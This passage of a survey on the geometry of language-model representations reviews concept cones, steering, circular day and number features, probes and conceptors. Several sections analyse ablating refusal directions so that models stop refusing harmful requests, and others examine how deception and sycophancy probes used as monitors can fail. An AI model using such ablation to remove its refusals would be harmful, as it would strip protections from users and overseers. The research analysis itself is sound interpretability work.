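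A second argument in the paper relies on changing the coordinates of the activations and adjusting the model's weights to compensate. Venkatesh and Kurapath note that applying this to a finished model would change the model. The argument therefore doesn't show that two different vectors work in the same model. Venkatesh and Kurapath also describe assumptions that could narrow the choice of vector, for example that the right one is sparse or keeps its effect across layers.

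Their experiments are much less convincing than the proof. They computed differences in means for formality, politeness and humour from 50 pairs of prompts each. They then added a random orthogonal vector to each difference in means, generated answers to 100 new prompts, and scored the text by counting typical words and other features of style. Their main measure was Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. By convention, values below 0.2 are negligible. These are the results for ten random vectors per trait:

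| Model and trait | Cohen's d, with and without the added vector | Correlation of the scores | Score with the orthogonal vector alone, relative to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, formality | 0.08 | 0.29 | 100.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, politeness | 0.09 | 0.41 | 100.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, humour | 0.07 | 0.04 | 100.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, formality | 0.10 | 0.19 | 96.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, politeness | 0.09 | 0.35 | 100.4% |
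| Llama 3.1 8B, humour | 0.12 | 0.02 | 95.9% |

The added vector probably changed the direction very little, so the small values of Cohen's d are weak evidence of a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath drew the added vector from vectors of length 1 and chose its strength so that the total length stayed about the same. They don't give the length of v, but adding an orthogonal vector keeps the total length about the same only if that vector is much shorter than v. If v has length 10, adding an orthogonal vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6°. Even if the addition made the total 1% longer, the turn would be only about 8°. We would expect two vectors that close together to have similar effects, whether or not the model has a null space.

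The last column raises a bigger problem, because a random vector with no component along v scored almost exactly as high as v. It is far more likely that neither vector changed the scores much than that random directions make text formal, polite or funny as well as a purpose-built vector does. In *The Confidence Manifold*, for instance, random directions had much less effect on a model's errors than the learned direction did.

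Average scores without steering would settle the matter, but the paper's text doesn't give them. It reports that formality scores under the two vectors differed by less than 0.023, or less than 2.5%, at every strength in both models. Together, these figures suggest that average scores were about 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1, which left little room for steering to raise them.

Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that the visible part of a random vector acts like turbulence, changing the outputs without pushing their meaning in any consistent direction. This could explain why adding a random vector to v does little. But if v really made the text more formal, the random vector should have scored much lower when used alone.

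The experiments therefore don't show how freely a steering vector can be chosen. The proof is still relevant to cones because it shows how a set of orthogonal vectors could share one effect, but it doesn't establish whether the vectors in any published cone do.

### The best answer from the cone study

Wollschläger and colleagues' best evidence against a single mechanism is the combined effect of their representationally independent directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate rose with each additional direction they ablated, and ablating four together raised it more than ablating the difference-in-means direction.

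The experiment shows that the directions aren't interchangeable copies of one signal. If they were, removing the first would leave nothing for the second to remove. But a single read-out direction can also produce a steady improvement. In the second invented model, ablating one basis vector lowers w·x by 2, and the model refuses when w·x is above 1. Suppose four harmful requests have components of 2, 4, 6 and 8 along w. Suppose also that the difference in means is orthogonal to the four basis vectors and accounts for the whole component in the first three requests, but only 6 of the 8 in the last.

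| Ablated | Components along w afterwards | Refusals stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 3 of 4 |
| One basis vector | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 1 of 4 |
| Two basis vectors | −2, 0, 2, 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Three basis vectors | −4, −2, 0, 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Four basis vectors | −6, −4, −2, 0 | 4 of 4 |

The success rate rises with each vector, and with four vectors it exceeds the rate for the difference in means, as in the real experiment. These five orthogonal directions can be representationally independent of one another and still act through w if later layers don't mix them.

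The difference in means is unlikely to be w, because ablating a direction independent of it barely changes how strongly the difference in means appears in the activations in most layers.

Another result from the same study counts more directly against the simplest version of the objection. If there is one read-out direction and ablating a given direction lowers w·x by the same amount on every prompt, a weaker direction succeeds only on prompts where a stronger one also succeeds. Trying several directions is then no better than using the strongest. But in Gemma 2 2B, trying a few directions from a cone did better than the same number of attempts with a single optimised direction. This is still compatible with one read-out direction if the activations' component along the ablated direction r varies between prompts, because the effect of ablation then varies too.

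### Three controls

The first control is to ablate to an average instead of to zero:

x′ = x − r(r·x) + r(r·μ)

For refusal, μ should be the average activation on harmless requests at the same layer and token position. The intervention then gives a harmful request the component along r that a harmless one typically has. The following numbers are invented, with w·r = 0.25:

| Component along r, harmful | Component along r, harmless | Change in w·x, ablation to zero | Change in w·x, ablation to the harmless average |
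|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 8 | 6 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 8 | −2 | 0 |

Ablation to zero gives the same result in all three cases, but the whole effect comes from a difference between harmful and harmless requests only in the first. If a published cone kept its success rates under this control, we could rule out a constant component as the explanation for its ablation results. The control would not show how many read-out directions there are, because several directions that carry real signals can feed into one read-out direction.

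The second control is to estimate w, remove it from the cone and test the cone again. A researcher can estimate w by computing the gradient of the log odds of refusal with respect to the activation. If later layers respond only to w·x, this gradient lies along w for every prompt. If they respond to two directions, the gradients for different prompts will generally spread over a plane. For example, in a model that refuses when either of two components is large, the gradient lies along the direction of whichever component is closer to causing refusal.

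The researcher would then replace each direction r in the cone with r − w(w·r), rescale it to length 1 and repeat the steering and ablation tests. If there is only one read-out direction, the new directions should have no effect. The test should use new prompts and the usual steering strength. For one prompt and a very small α, removing the component along the gradient always removes the effect, however many mechanisms the model has, because a smooth function has only one gradient at each point.

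Wollschläger and colleagues similarly trained a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means, and it still worked. But the difference in means needn't be the read-out direction w. If the difference in means has an overlap of 0.5 with w, a direction orthogonal to it can have an overlap of up to 0.87 with w and may steer the model better than the difference in means does. For the same reason, the near-zero cosines in the truth study would not rule out a shared read-out direction, even if they reflected something in the model.

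The third control compares the downstream effects of the basis vectors. A researcher would steer with each vector in a separate run, subtract the activations of an unsteered run, and compare the resulting changes at every later layer. Comparing changes is better than comparing whole activations, because whole activations also share everything that comes from the prompt.

The residual stream also carries the added vector itself forward, which can hide a shared effect. Suppose that steering with αbᵢ leads later layers to add αβu, where u is the same direction for every basis vector and orthogonal to all of them. The total change is αbᵢ + αβu, and the cosine between the changes for two basis vectors is

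β²/(1 + β²).

For β = 1, the cosine is only 0.5, even though the later layers respond identically to both vectors. Subtracting αbᵢ from each change before comparing them raises the cosine to 1. Repeating the comparison with random vectors of the same length would give a baseline for how similar the changes are when nothing links the vectors to refusal.

The changes have to become similar near the output because every basis vector leads to the same kind of answer, so the earlier layers are more informative. If the changes become similar within a few layers of the steering, the basis vectors probably feed into one computation. If the changes stay different through most of the model, a single read-out direction just after the steering layer can't explain the cone.

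## Which findings count against linear representation, and do cones?

Later layers still respond to directions, whether a cone works through one read-out direction or several. But some concepts can't be represented by a single direction, and the best-known example is the days of the week.

### The days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) questioned the claim that every concept in a language model lies along a line. To find exceptions without guessing them in advance, they used sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. If the activations for a concept form a circle, an autoencoder could rebuild every point from two orthogonal directions, but it would need both for almost every point. Training penalises using several directions at once, so the autoencoder tends to learn many directions around the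 circle and use only a few for any one point. Neighbouring directions have high cosine similarity, so Engels and colleagues grouped the directions by this measure, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes.

In GPT-2, one of 1,000 groups had the days of the week arranged in a circle in calendar order. Another group had the same arrangement for the months, and a third had it for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

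A pattern that fills a plane doesn't rule out one-dimensional features, because two of those together also fill a plane. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits in one of two ways:

- It splits into parts that vary independently, as the latitude and longitude of a place might.
- It splits into parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog might if each had its own direction.

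The two coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent. If the circle has radius 1 and the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0, and rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence. The seven days of the week lie on a circle, so no line passes through more than two of them. Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues scored how close each group came to having these two properties. Days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively among the 1,000 groups. The researchers don't know why they found so few other groups they could interpret, so it remains unclear how common such features are.

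To test whether models use the circle, the researchers asked 49 questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 29, and GPT-2 answered only 8. GPT-2 also has the circle, so a model can have one without being able to calculate with it.

The researchers then changed the day represented inside the two larger models. To turn Monday into Friday, they moved the activation to Friday's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about Friday. Since the rest of the activation no longer differed between days, the position in the plane was enough to produce this effect.

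Linear tools are still partly useful for circular features. Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days follow at equal angles around a circle of radius 1. Along the direction (1, 0), Monday has a component of 1, Tuesday and Sunday each have 0.62, and the other four days have negative components. A linear probe can therefore pick out Monday with any threshold between 0.62 and 1, and six more probes can pick out the other days.

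But adding a fixed vector can't move every day forward by one. Adding (−0.38, 0.78) turns Monday into Tuesday, but adding it to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is well outside the circle and at an angle slightly back towards Wednesday rather than forward towards Friday. The model has to rotate the activation within the plane instead.

### Linear doesn't have to mean one-dimensional

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah responded that his own team had used "linear representation" for two different claims. One is that every feature has a single dimension. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which he describes with two conditions:

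- Composition as addition: the model represents several features at once by adding their vectors.
- Intensity as scaling: the model represents more or less of a feature by making its vector longer or shorter.

A circle can meet both conditions, adding and scaling. Each day of the week is a ray from the centre, and a stronger signal for that day lies further out along the same ray. Olah considers these conditions more important than the number of dimensions. He thinks most interpretability methods need little change if some features have several dimensions, but that researchers are "back to the drawing board" if features don't add and scale. Engels and colleagues accept this distinction, and call their circles linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

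Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, write this wider hypothesis as a sum:

x = a₁v₁(z₁) + a₂v₂(z₂) + …

As in the usual account of superposition, aᵢ is the strength of a feature, but the feature's direction vᵢ now depends on a value zᵢ. For the days of the week, z is the day and v(z) is its place on the circle. If each vᵢ is constant, this is the ordinary linear representation hypothesis.

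The wider hypothesis is harder to refute. If every value of a concept may have its own direction, hardly any arrangement of a few values counts against it. It still rules out some codes, including one that Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) describe in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a single running state, to repeat a list of tokens. The smallest networks marked a token's position by the size of its vector, and the researchers compare the resulting layers to an onion.

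For example, let token A be (1, 0) and token B be (0, 1), and multiply the first token in a list by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The list A, B, A becomes

(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

If the second token is A, the first coordinate is 0.1, 0.11, 1.1 or 1.11. If the second token is B, it is 0, 0.01, 1 or 1.01. No threshold separates the two groups, and the second coordinate adds no information because the coordinates always sum to 1.11. A linear probe therefore can't read the second token. Scaling also fails, because shrinking a token's vector to a tenth moves the token to the next position instead of making it weaker.

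Onion codes are the clearest counterexample to linear representation, because features in them can't be read out linearly and scaling a feature's vector doesn't correspond to changing its intensity. But they come from small recurrent networks, not transformers, and larger recurrent networks in the same study learned linear representations.

### Seven spokes instead of a ring

Even if the days of the week need more than one dimension, they could be either one continuous feature or seven separate ones that share a plane. Olah suggested that continuity would favour a single feature, for example if a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues had found signs of this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" leaned towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

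Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea again, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They found the same lean, but times of day turned the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", turned it by similar amounts.

They then had the model predict the hour at which a train leaves on a Wednesday. Moving the activation halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it equally far along a direction outside the circle's plane that separated late times from early ones changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model evidently represents the time of day along a separate direction.

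Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the ring in equal steps at layer 2. The output hardly changed near each day's position and changed quickly between days. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft and colleagues had reported smooth changes, but they steered close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 on the same prompts, the changes were uneven.

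Uncertainty about the day didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved along the line from one day towards the centre of the ring, rather than around the ring. When the sentence favoured neither day, the activation was 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence named one day with certainty.

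In ordinary text, the words before a day mostly shift the activations for all seven days by the same vector. Across 32,799 excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day varied enough to partly fill the gaps, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, which at first seemed to contradict the claim above. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which reduced the spread to 0.23 times the radius.

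These results weaken the case for a continuous ring, but they fit Olah's two conditions well, since the context adds a vector and uncertainty shortens one. The seven days still don't fit on a single direction. The result may not apply to concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, because a week has only seven days. Gupta and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues in which a model represented cyclic concepts in a circle but didn't use the circle for the calculation. The intervention by Engels and colleagues therefore may not reflect how models handle calendars in general.

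### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have a natural order, so a line would seem the obvious way to represent them. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a line and several circles together. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and described the activation for a number a as a combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

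The first term is a straight line. Each value of T adds a circle that the number goes around once every T steps. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like the thread of a screw. On the circle for T = 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 37 share a position, so this circle records the last digit.

A model can add on these circles by adding angles. For 37 + 25, on the circle for T = 10, 37 is at 7/10 of a turn and 25 is at 5/10. These add up to 12/10, the same position as 2/10, so the last digit of the answer is 2. On the circle for T = 100, 37/100 plus 25/100 gives 62/100. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that all three models add in roughly this way, and trace the steps in detail in GPT-J.

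To test the helix, they gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number and then replaced the activation at that number. They measured how much the score of the right answer rose with the original activation for the right number, with the helix's approximation of it, and with an approximation from the directions along which activations vary most:

| Task | Original activation | Directions of most variation | Helix |
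|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovered most of the effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. Removing the helix's dimensions damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation. But on three of the other tasks, the helix did worse than the directions of most variation, so the models probably represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

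The helix counts against the claim that a concept has one dimension, because the model needs the circles as well as the line. It is still compatible with linear read-out, since one probe can read a number's approximate size from the line and another can read its parity from the circle for T = 2.

### Why a model would bend a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line endings in text with a fixed line width. To do this, the model has to keep track of how many characters the line already contains. After layer 1, a linear probe explains 98.5% of the variance in this count, which makes the count look one-dimensional. But when the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation.

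The researchers then changed where the model broke the line by replacing only the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for another count. Removing the subspace strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. The accuracy of a linear probe is therefore weak evidence about whether a representation is one-dimensional.

The curve helps the model compare the character count with the width of the line of text. An attention head compares two vectors through their dot product. For two points on a circle of radius 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when the points coincide. If both numbers lay on a straight line instead, the dot product would be their product, which keeps growing as the count grows and doesn't peak where the two match. The model uses attention heads that rotate one curve relative to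 the other, so that the match occurs shortly before the line of text is full. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters remain.

Bending also makes neighbouring counts easier to tell apart. Keeping 150 counts well separated on a straight line would require some very long vectors, but a curve that winds through several dimensions can separate them with vectors of similar length.

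The last step is linear again. The model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly orthogonal subspaces, and a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. When Gurnee and colleagues applied such a boundary to real activations, it ranked a random line break above a random non-break 91% of the time. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* also reports features in open models that respond most strongly at a certain position in the line and less on either side.

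Modell and colleagues argue that storing a value along a curve lets later layers read more functions of it linearly. Suppose a model stores a value z between 0 and 1 as (z, z²). A probe with weights (1, −1) returns z − z², which is 0 at both ends and largest at z = 0.5, so a single dot product can detect the middle of the range. If the model stored z along a straight line, a probe's output could only rise or fall steadily as z increases.

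They also explain how distances along such a curve could match distances between values. Suppose the cosine between the directions for two nearby values is about 1 − cd², where d is the difference between the values and c is a constant. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, so here it is about 2cd², and the distance is about √(2c) times d. The length of each small step along the curve is therefore proportional to the change in value, and so is the total length of a path. The straight-line distance between two far-apart points can be misleading because the line cuts across the curve's bends.

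In GPT-2, years lay along a curve in almost exact calendar order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Modell and colleagues also found loops for colours and dates, but in an OpenAI model that turns a text into a single vector, so these loops are weaker evidence about the residual stream.

### Directions that change during a conversation

A concept could lie along one direction at every moment and still pose a problem for linear representation if the direction's meaning depended on the context. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe to tell factual answers from non-factual ones, using the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one, so a negative result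 means the wrong answer scored higher.

When the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few exchanges with reversed answers, the probe's scores reversed, and it began to rate wrong answers as factual. The probe may have detected which answer was expected instead of which was true. To rule this out, the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data and obtained a probe that gave the right result with and without the prompt.

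Even this probe failed in longer conversations, such as one in which the model discussed its own consciousness and another in which it ended up describing itself as a god. Scores for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same, but scores for questions about the topic of the conversation turned negative. This happened even when another model had written the conversation, but the effect was much weaker when the text was clearly a science-fiction story. Lampinen and colleagues also report that steering along one direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

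These results challenge the assumption that a direction keeps its label, but they don't show that the representation is curved. The probe still separated the two answers, but with their labels reversed. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adapts to a role. If so, the direction may represent what the current character would accept as true, and its meaning may not have changed.

The same problem could affect truth cones. Yu and colleagues gave their models one short statement at a time, so they measured success only at the start of a conversation. A cone that works there could fail, or have the opposite effect, after several turns on the same topic.

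### Overlapping directions and the cylinder

Steering's effects also vary from one input to the next, even outside conversations. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain this by dropping the assumption that unrelated concepts have orthogonal directions, but they keep the assumption that each concept has a fixed direction.

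For a given input, the axis of the cylinder is the difference between the input's activation and one that would express the target concept fluently. This difference is a sum of contributions from many overlapping concepts. A steering vector that researchers estimate from other examples will usually point slightly away from this axis, and the side toward which it deviates can matter.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the target concept contributes (3, 2) and all other concepts together contribute (3, −2). The axis is their sum, (6, 0). The steering vectors (6, 1) and (6, −1) are both 9.5° from the axis, but (6, 1) contains 1.25 times the target's contribution and 0.75 times that of the others, while (6, −1) has those amounts swapped. So (6, 1) should activate the target concept more easily. Gao and colleagues call the favourable sides of the axis sensitive sectors. They argue that researchers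 can't predict these sectors from the difference between two activations, because many mixtures of concepts add up to the same difference.

The supporting experiments cover 100 concepts in several models. But part of the geometry needs no experiment. The axis is defined as the sum of the vectors, so their sideways contributions always cancel, as 2 and −2 do in the example. Superposition already allows directions to overlap, so the hypothesis mainly challenges the idea that steering can change one concept without affecting any other.

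The cylindrical hypothesis is therefore a version of linear representation. It would also explain why different directions from a refusal cone work on somewhat different prompts. Each prompt would have its own axis, and a given direction would deviate from some of these axes toward the favourable side and from others toward the unfavourable side.

### Where cones belong

Yu and colleagues write that concept cones take interpretability "beyond linear assumptions", but they concede that their results don't prove that truth has a non-linear representation. The concession describes cones better, because steering with a member of a cone adds a fixed vector, and ablating one multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix. The cone itself is convex, meaning that if two vectors are in it, so is every point on the straight line between them.

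Concept cones don't count against two of the four claims behind the linear representation hypothesis. The experiments don't test whether a linear probe can read the concept, and they support the claim that adding a vector can change it, since they find many vectors that do so. If a cone with two or more dimensions passes its tests, it refutes the claim that only one direction can change the concept. It may also refute the claim that the concept has one dimension, depending on whether all the vectors in the cone work through a single read-out direction.

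A circle challenges the linear representation hypothesis in a different way, because position on it carries information:

| | Circle of weekdays | Concept cone |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers measure first | Where activations lie | What interventions do |
| Moving from one direction to another | Changes the day | Should leave the behaviour the same |
| Mixing two directions | Can point to other days | Should give the same behaviour again |

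The average of Monday and Thursday on the circle is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre. If we rescale it to length 1, as in a cone search, it points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. The days of the week therefore can't form a concept cone in which every member means the same thing. Engels and colleagues describe their circles as cones because the circle widens as the signal gets stronger, but each ray on that surface stands for a different day.

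A cone for a single day would hardly fit in the plane of the circle either. If later layers map each direction to the nearest day, only a seventh of the circle, or about 51°, maps to Monday, while a two-dimensional cone spans 90°. If a plane encoded a choice between two opposite answers, each answer would cover 180°, enough for a two-dimensional cone. This may be one reason researchers have found cones for refusal and for "Yes" and "No" answers, where the model has only two options.

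## Can a cone replace a linear probe?

Developers use linear probes to monitor models, for example to flag conversations in which a model may be deceiving a user. A concept cone also consists of directions, but it can't do this job as it stands, because nothing in its definition assigns a score to an input. The two tools come from different data and have to pass different tests:

| | Linear probe | Concept cone |
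|---|---|---|
| What researchers fit it to | Labelled activations | The model's output under intervention |
| What each fitting step takes | Stored activations | Running the model forwards and backwards |
| What it provides | A score for each input | Directions to add or ablate |
| How researchers judge it | How well its scores rank new inputs | How many answers change, and what else changes |

### Turning a cone into a detector

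A researcher could still build a detector from a cone. An activation x has one coordinate for each basis vector, bᵢ·x, and the researcher can turn these coordinates into a score in at least three ways. For example, if b₁ = (1, 0, 0), b₂ = (0, 1, 0) and x = (2, −1, 3), the coordinates are 2 and −1.

- **Largest projection:** the score is the largest coordinate, here 2.
- **Distance to the cone:** keeping the positive coordinates and setting the rest to zero gives the nearest point, (2, 0, 0), which is 3.2 away from x.
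- **Classifier on the coordinates:** the researcher fits a logistic regression to the two coordinates instead of all three entries of x.

The largest projection onto any basis vector is high whenever one coordinate is high, which would suit a model in which any of several causes can lead to a refusal. But it depends on the choice of basis. If the part of an activation inside a five-dimensional cone has length 10, the largest projection is 10 when that part points along a basis vector, but only about 4.5 when it points along the centre of the cone, where directions tend to control the behaviour best.

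Distance to the cone is a poor score in a high-dimensional space because almost all of it comes from the part of the activation outside the cone's span. An activation of length 100 is 100 away from the cone if it has no positive coordinates, and still 99.5 away if its projection onto the cone has length 10. The angle to the cone works better because it compares the projection with the activation's length. The nearest point in the cone is easy to find only because the basis vectors are orthogonal. In the dictionary cones of Rocchi and colleagues, where directions can overlap, an autoencoder with non-negative coefficients maps each activation to a point in the cone, but not necessarily the nearest one.

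A classifier on the coordinates is a linear probe whose weights must lie in the cone's span. A full probe can use every dimension, so with enough labelled data it should do at least as well. With little data, the restriction could help by reducing overfitting. A probe with 3,584 weights can almost always fit 200 random labels perfectly, which a probe with five weights can almost never do.

All these detectors work only if the coordinates differ between inputs with and without the concept, and the definition of a cone doesn't require that difference. The invented four-dimensional refusal cone passed the steering and ablation tests, but its coordinates were the same for harmful and harmless requests, so none of these detectors could separate the two kinds of request.

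The truth cones in Gemma 2 9B may be close to this case. Yu and colleagues report near-zero cosines between the difference in means and every basis vector after the first. If the difference in means comes from the same layer, token and kind of statement as the coordinates, then true and false statements have nearly the same average coordinate along each of those later vectors. A classifier could still use the later coordinates to cancel noise in the first, but they would be nearly useless by themselves.

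No one appears to have published a test of any of these detectors on a cone found by gradient search. The closest work fits cones to labelled data instead. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) trained round cones to recognise 14 kinds of harmful content from Qwen3.5-9B's activations, after passing them through a sparse autoencoder. Each cone has a tip, an axis and an opening angle, and flags any point whose direction from the tip is within that angle of the axis. When the angle is 90°, the cone is a half-space and the test is an ordinary linear probe with a threshold.

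A joint model of all the categories reached 95.6% accuracy with 36 cones and 94.0% with 36 flat boundaries. Uehara and colleagues attribute the gap partly to not having rescaled the flat boundaries' vectors to equal length. When they trained a separate detector for each category from the same starting points, the cones were more accurate in five categories, the flat boundaries were more accurate in five, and they tied in the other two. Nine of the 36 cones in the joint model had opened all the way to 90°.

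Other studies also suggest that curved boundaries add little. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks on three language models and four datasets, and the two had nearly the same accuracy at each layer. *SwordBench* (2026) found that linear probes detected concepts in image models as well as non-linear ones did.

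### How each tool can mislead

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. Training rewards it for separating the labels, so it may rely on anything that accompanies the concept in the training data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained deception probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each training pair used the same true statement twice, once with instructions describing the model as honest and once with instructions describing the model as deceptive. Three of the five probes separated new pairs perfectly. But in role-play scenarios where the answers also differed, the best probe ranked a random deceptive example above a random honest one only 71% of the time.

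A shortcut may also have inflated the scores of the sycophancy probes. In each example, a professor states a belief and the assistant agrees or disagrees. Only agreement with a false belief counts as sycophantic, but 29% of the non-sycophantic training replies agree with a true belief. A probe that detected only agreement would rank a sycophantic reply above a non-sycophantic one 71% of the time and tie them the other 29%. If ties count as half, it would score 85.5%.

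The best sycophancy probe scored 97.6% on new examples of the same kind, so it must detect more than agreement, but it scored only 87.9% on arithmetic questions. If genuine agreement is about as common in the arithmetic set as in the original one, the probe did hardly better there than one that detects only agreement. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't test for this shortcut.

Optimised vectors have the opposite weakness, since activations on ordinary inputs may barely vary along them. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 0.1 along one such vector v, and their averages with and without the concept differ by 0.02. A detector along v would rank a random positive example above a random negative one only 56% of the time. Steering with α = 20 could still flip every answer, because it moves the activation 200 standard deviations from its usual value.

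Wollschläger and colleagues checked one of their independent refusal directions and found that changing the input text can move activations along it. Researchers could check a whole cone by measuring how much activations on ordinary text vary along each basis vector and comparing that variation with the steering strength.

### Two directions for truth

Before anyone searched for truth cones, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, had already described truth with two dimensions, and they did so to build a better detector. They approximate the activation for a statement as

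x ≈ μ + τg + τpq,

where τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is the general truth direction. The vector q is the polarity-sensitive direction, which separates true from false in opposite ways for plain and negated statements. With g = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1), four statements look like this:

| Statement | x − μ | Score along g | Score along g + q |
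|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Peru (false) | (−1, −1) | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Peru (true) | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 |

The difference in means for plain statements points along g + q, and a probe along that direction can't distinguish true from false negated statements. This would explain why some truth probes fail on negated statements, and why Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and their negations along another roughly orthogonal to it. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements recovers g.

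The plane of g and q isn't a truth cone, because steering along q moves plain statements towards true and negated ones towards false. A cone search that used only plain statements couldn't detect this, because steering along g, q or any non-negative mixture of them moves a plain false statement towards the true ones. Yu and colleagues trained on plain statements, so some of their basis vectors could resemble q. Testing the finished cones on negated statements would show whether any do.

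### Conceptors

A conceptor is a matrix that keeps the directions in which a set of activations is strong and shrinks the others. Researchers compute it directly from activations, without a gradient search. They first find the activations' principal directions, and let s be the average squared component along one of them. The conceptor multiplies the component along that direction by

s / (s + 1/a²),

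where a, the aperture, controls how much it keeps. For a = 10, it keeps 99% of the component if s = 1, half if s = 0.01 and 1% if s = 0.0001. Steering with a conceptor therefore pulls an activation softly towards an ellipsoid around the training activations. An ellipsoid centred on zero contains −x whenever it contains x, so a conceptor can't distinguish a direction from its opposite, whereas a cone can.

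Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, used conceptors to make GPT-J perform simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word. They compared this with adding the average activation from examples of the task, with and without subtracting a background average first. These are the best accuracies across all layers and settings:

| Task | Average added | Average minus background added | Conceptor |
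|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite of a word | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% |
| Capital of a country | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% |
| Present to past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% |
| Capitalising a word | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% |

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2026) found smaller gains on less mechanical concepts. They measured how often the steered answer scored higher on the target concept than the unsteered one. For sentiment, on 500 new prompts, answers steered with conceptors scored higher 68% of the time in Gemma 2 2B and 72% in Gemma 2 9B, beating the best vector they tried by 12 and 11 percentage points. For political leaning and depression, the lead was between 2 and 9 points.

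The study's difference-in-means baseline is weaker than the usual one. It averages positive and negative sentences together and subtracts the average for random sentences, so the resulting vector doesn't point from negative to positive. The study therefore doesn't show that conceptors beat the usual difference in means.

The 13% rate of garbled output applies only to a gentle form of conceptor steering, which blends the conceptor's result with the original activation. Replacing the activation with the conceptor's result steered more strongly but garbled the output in 38% of settings, compared with 30% for the modified difference in means.

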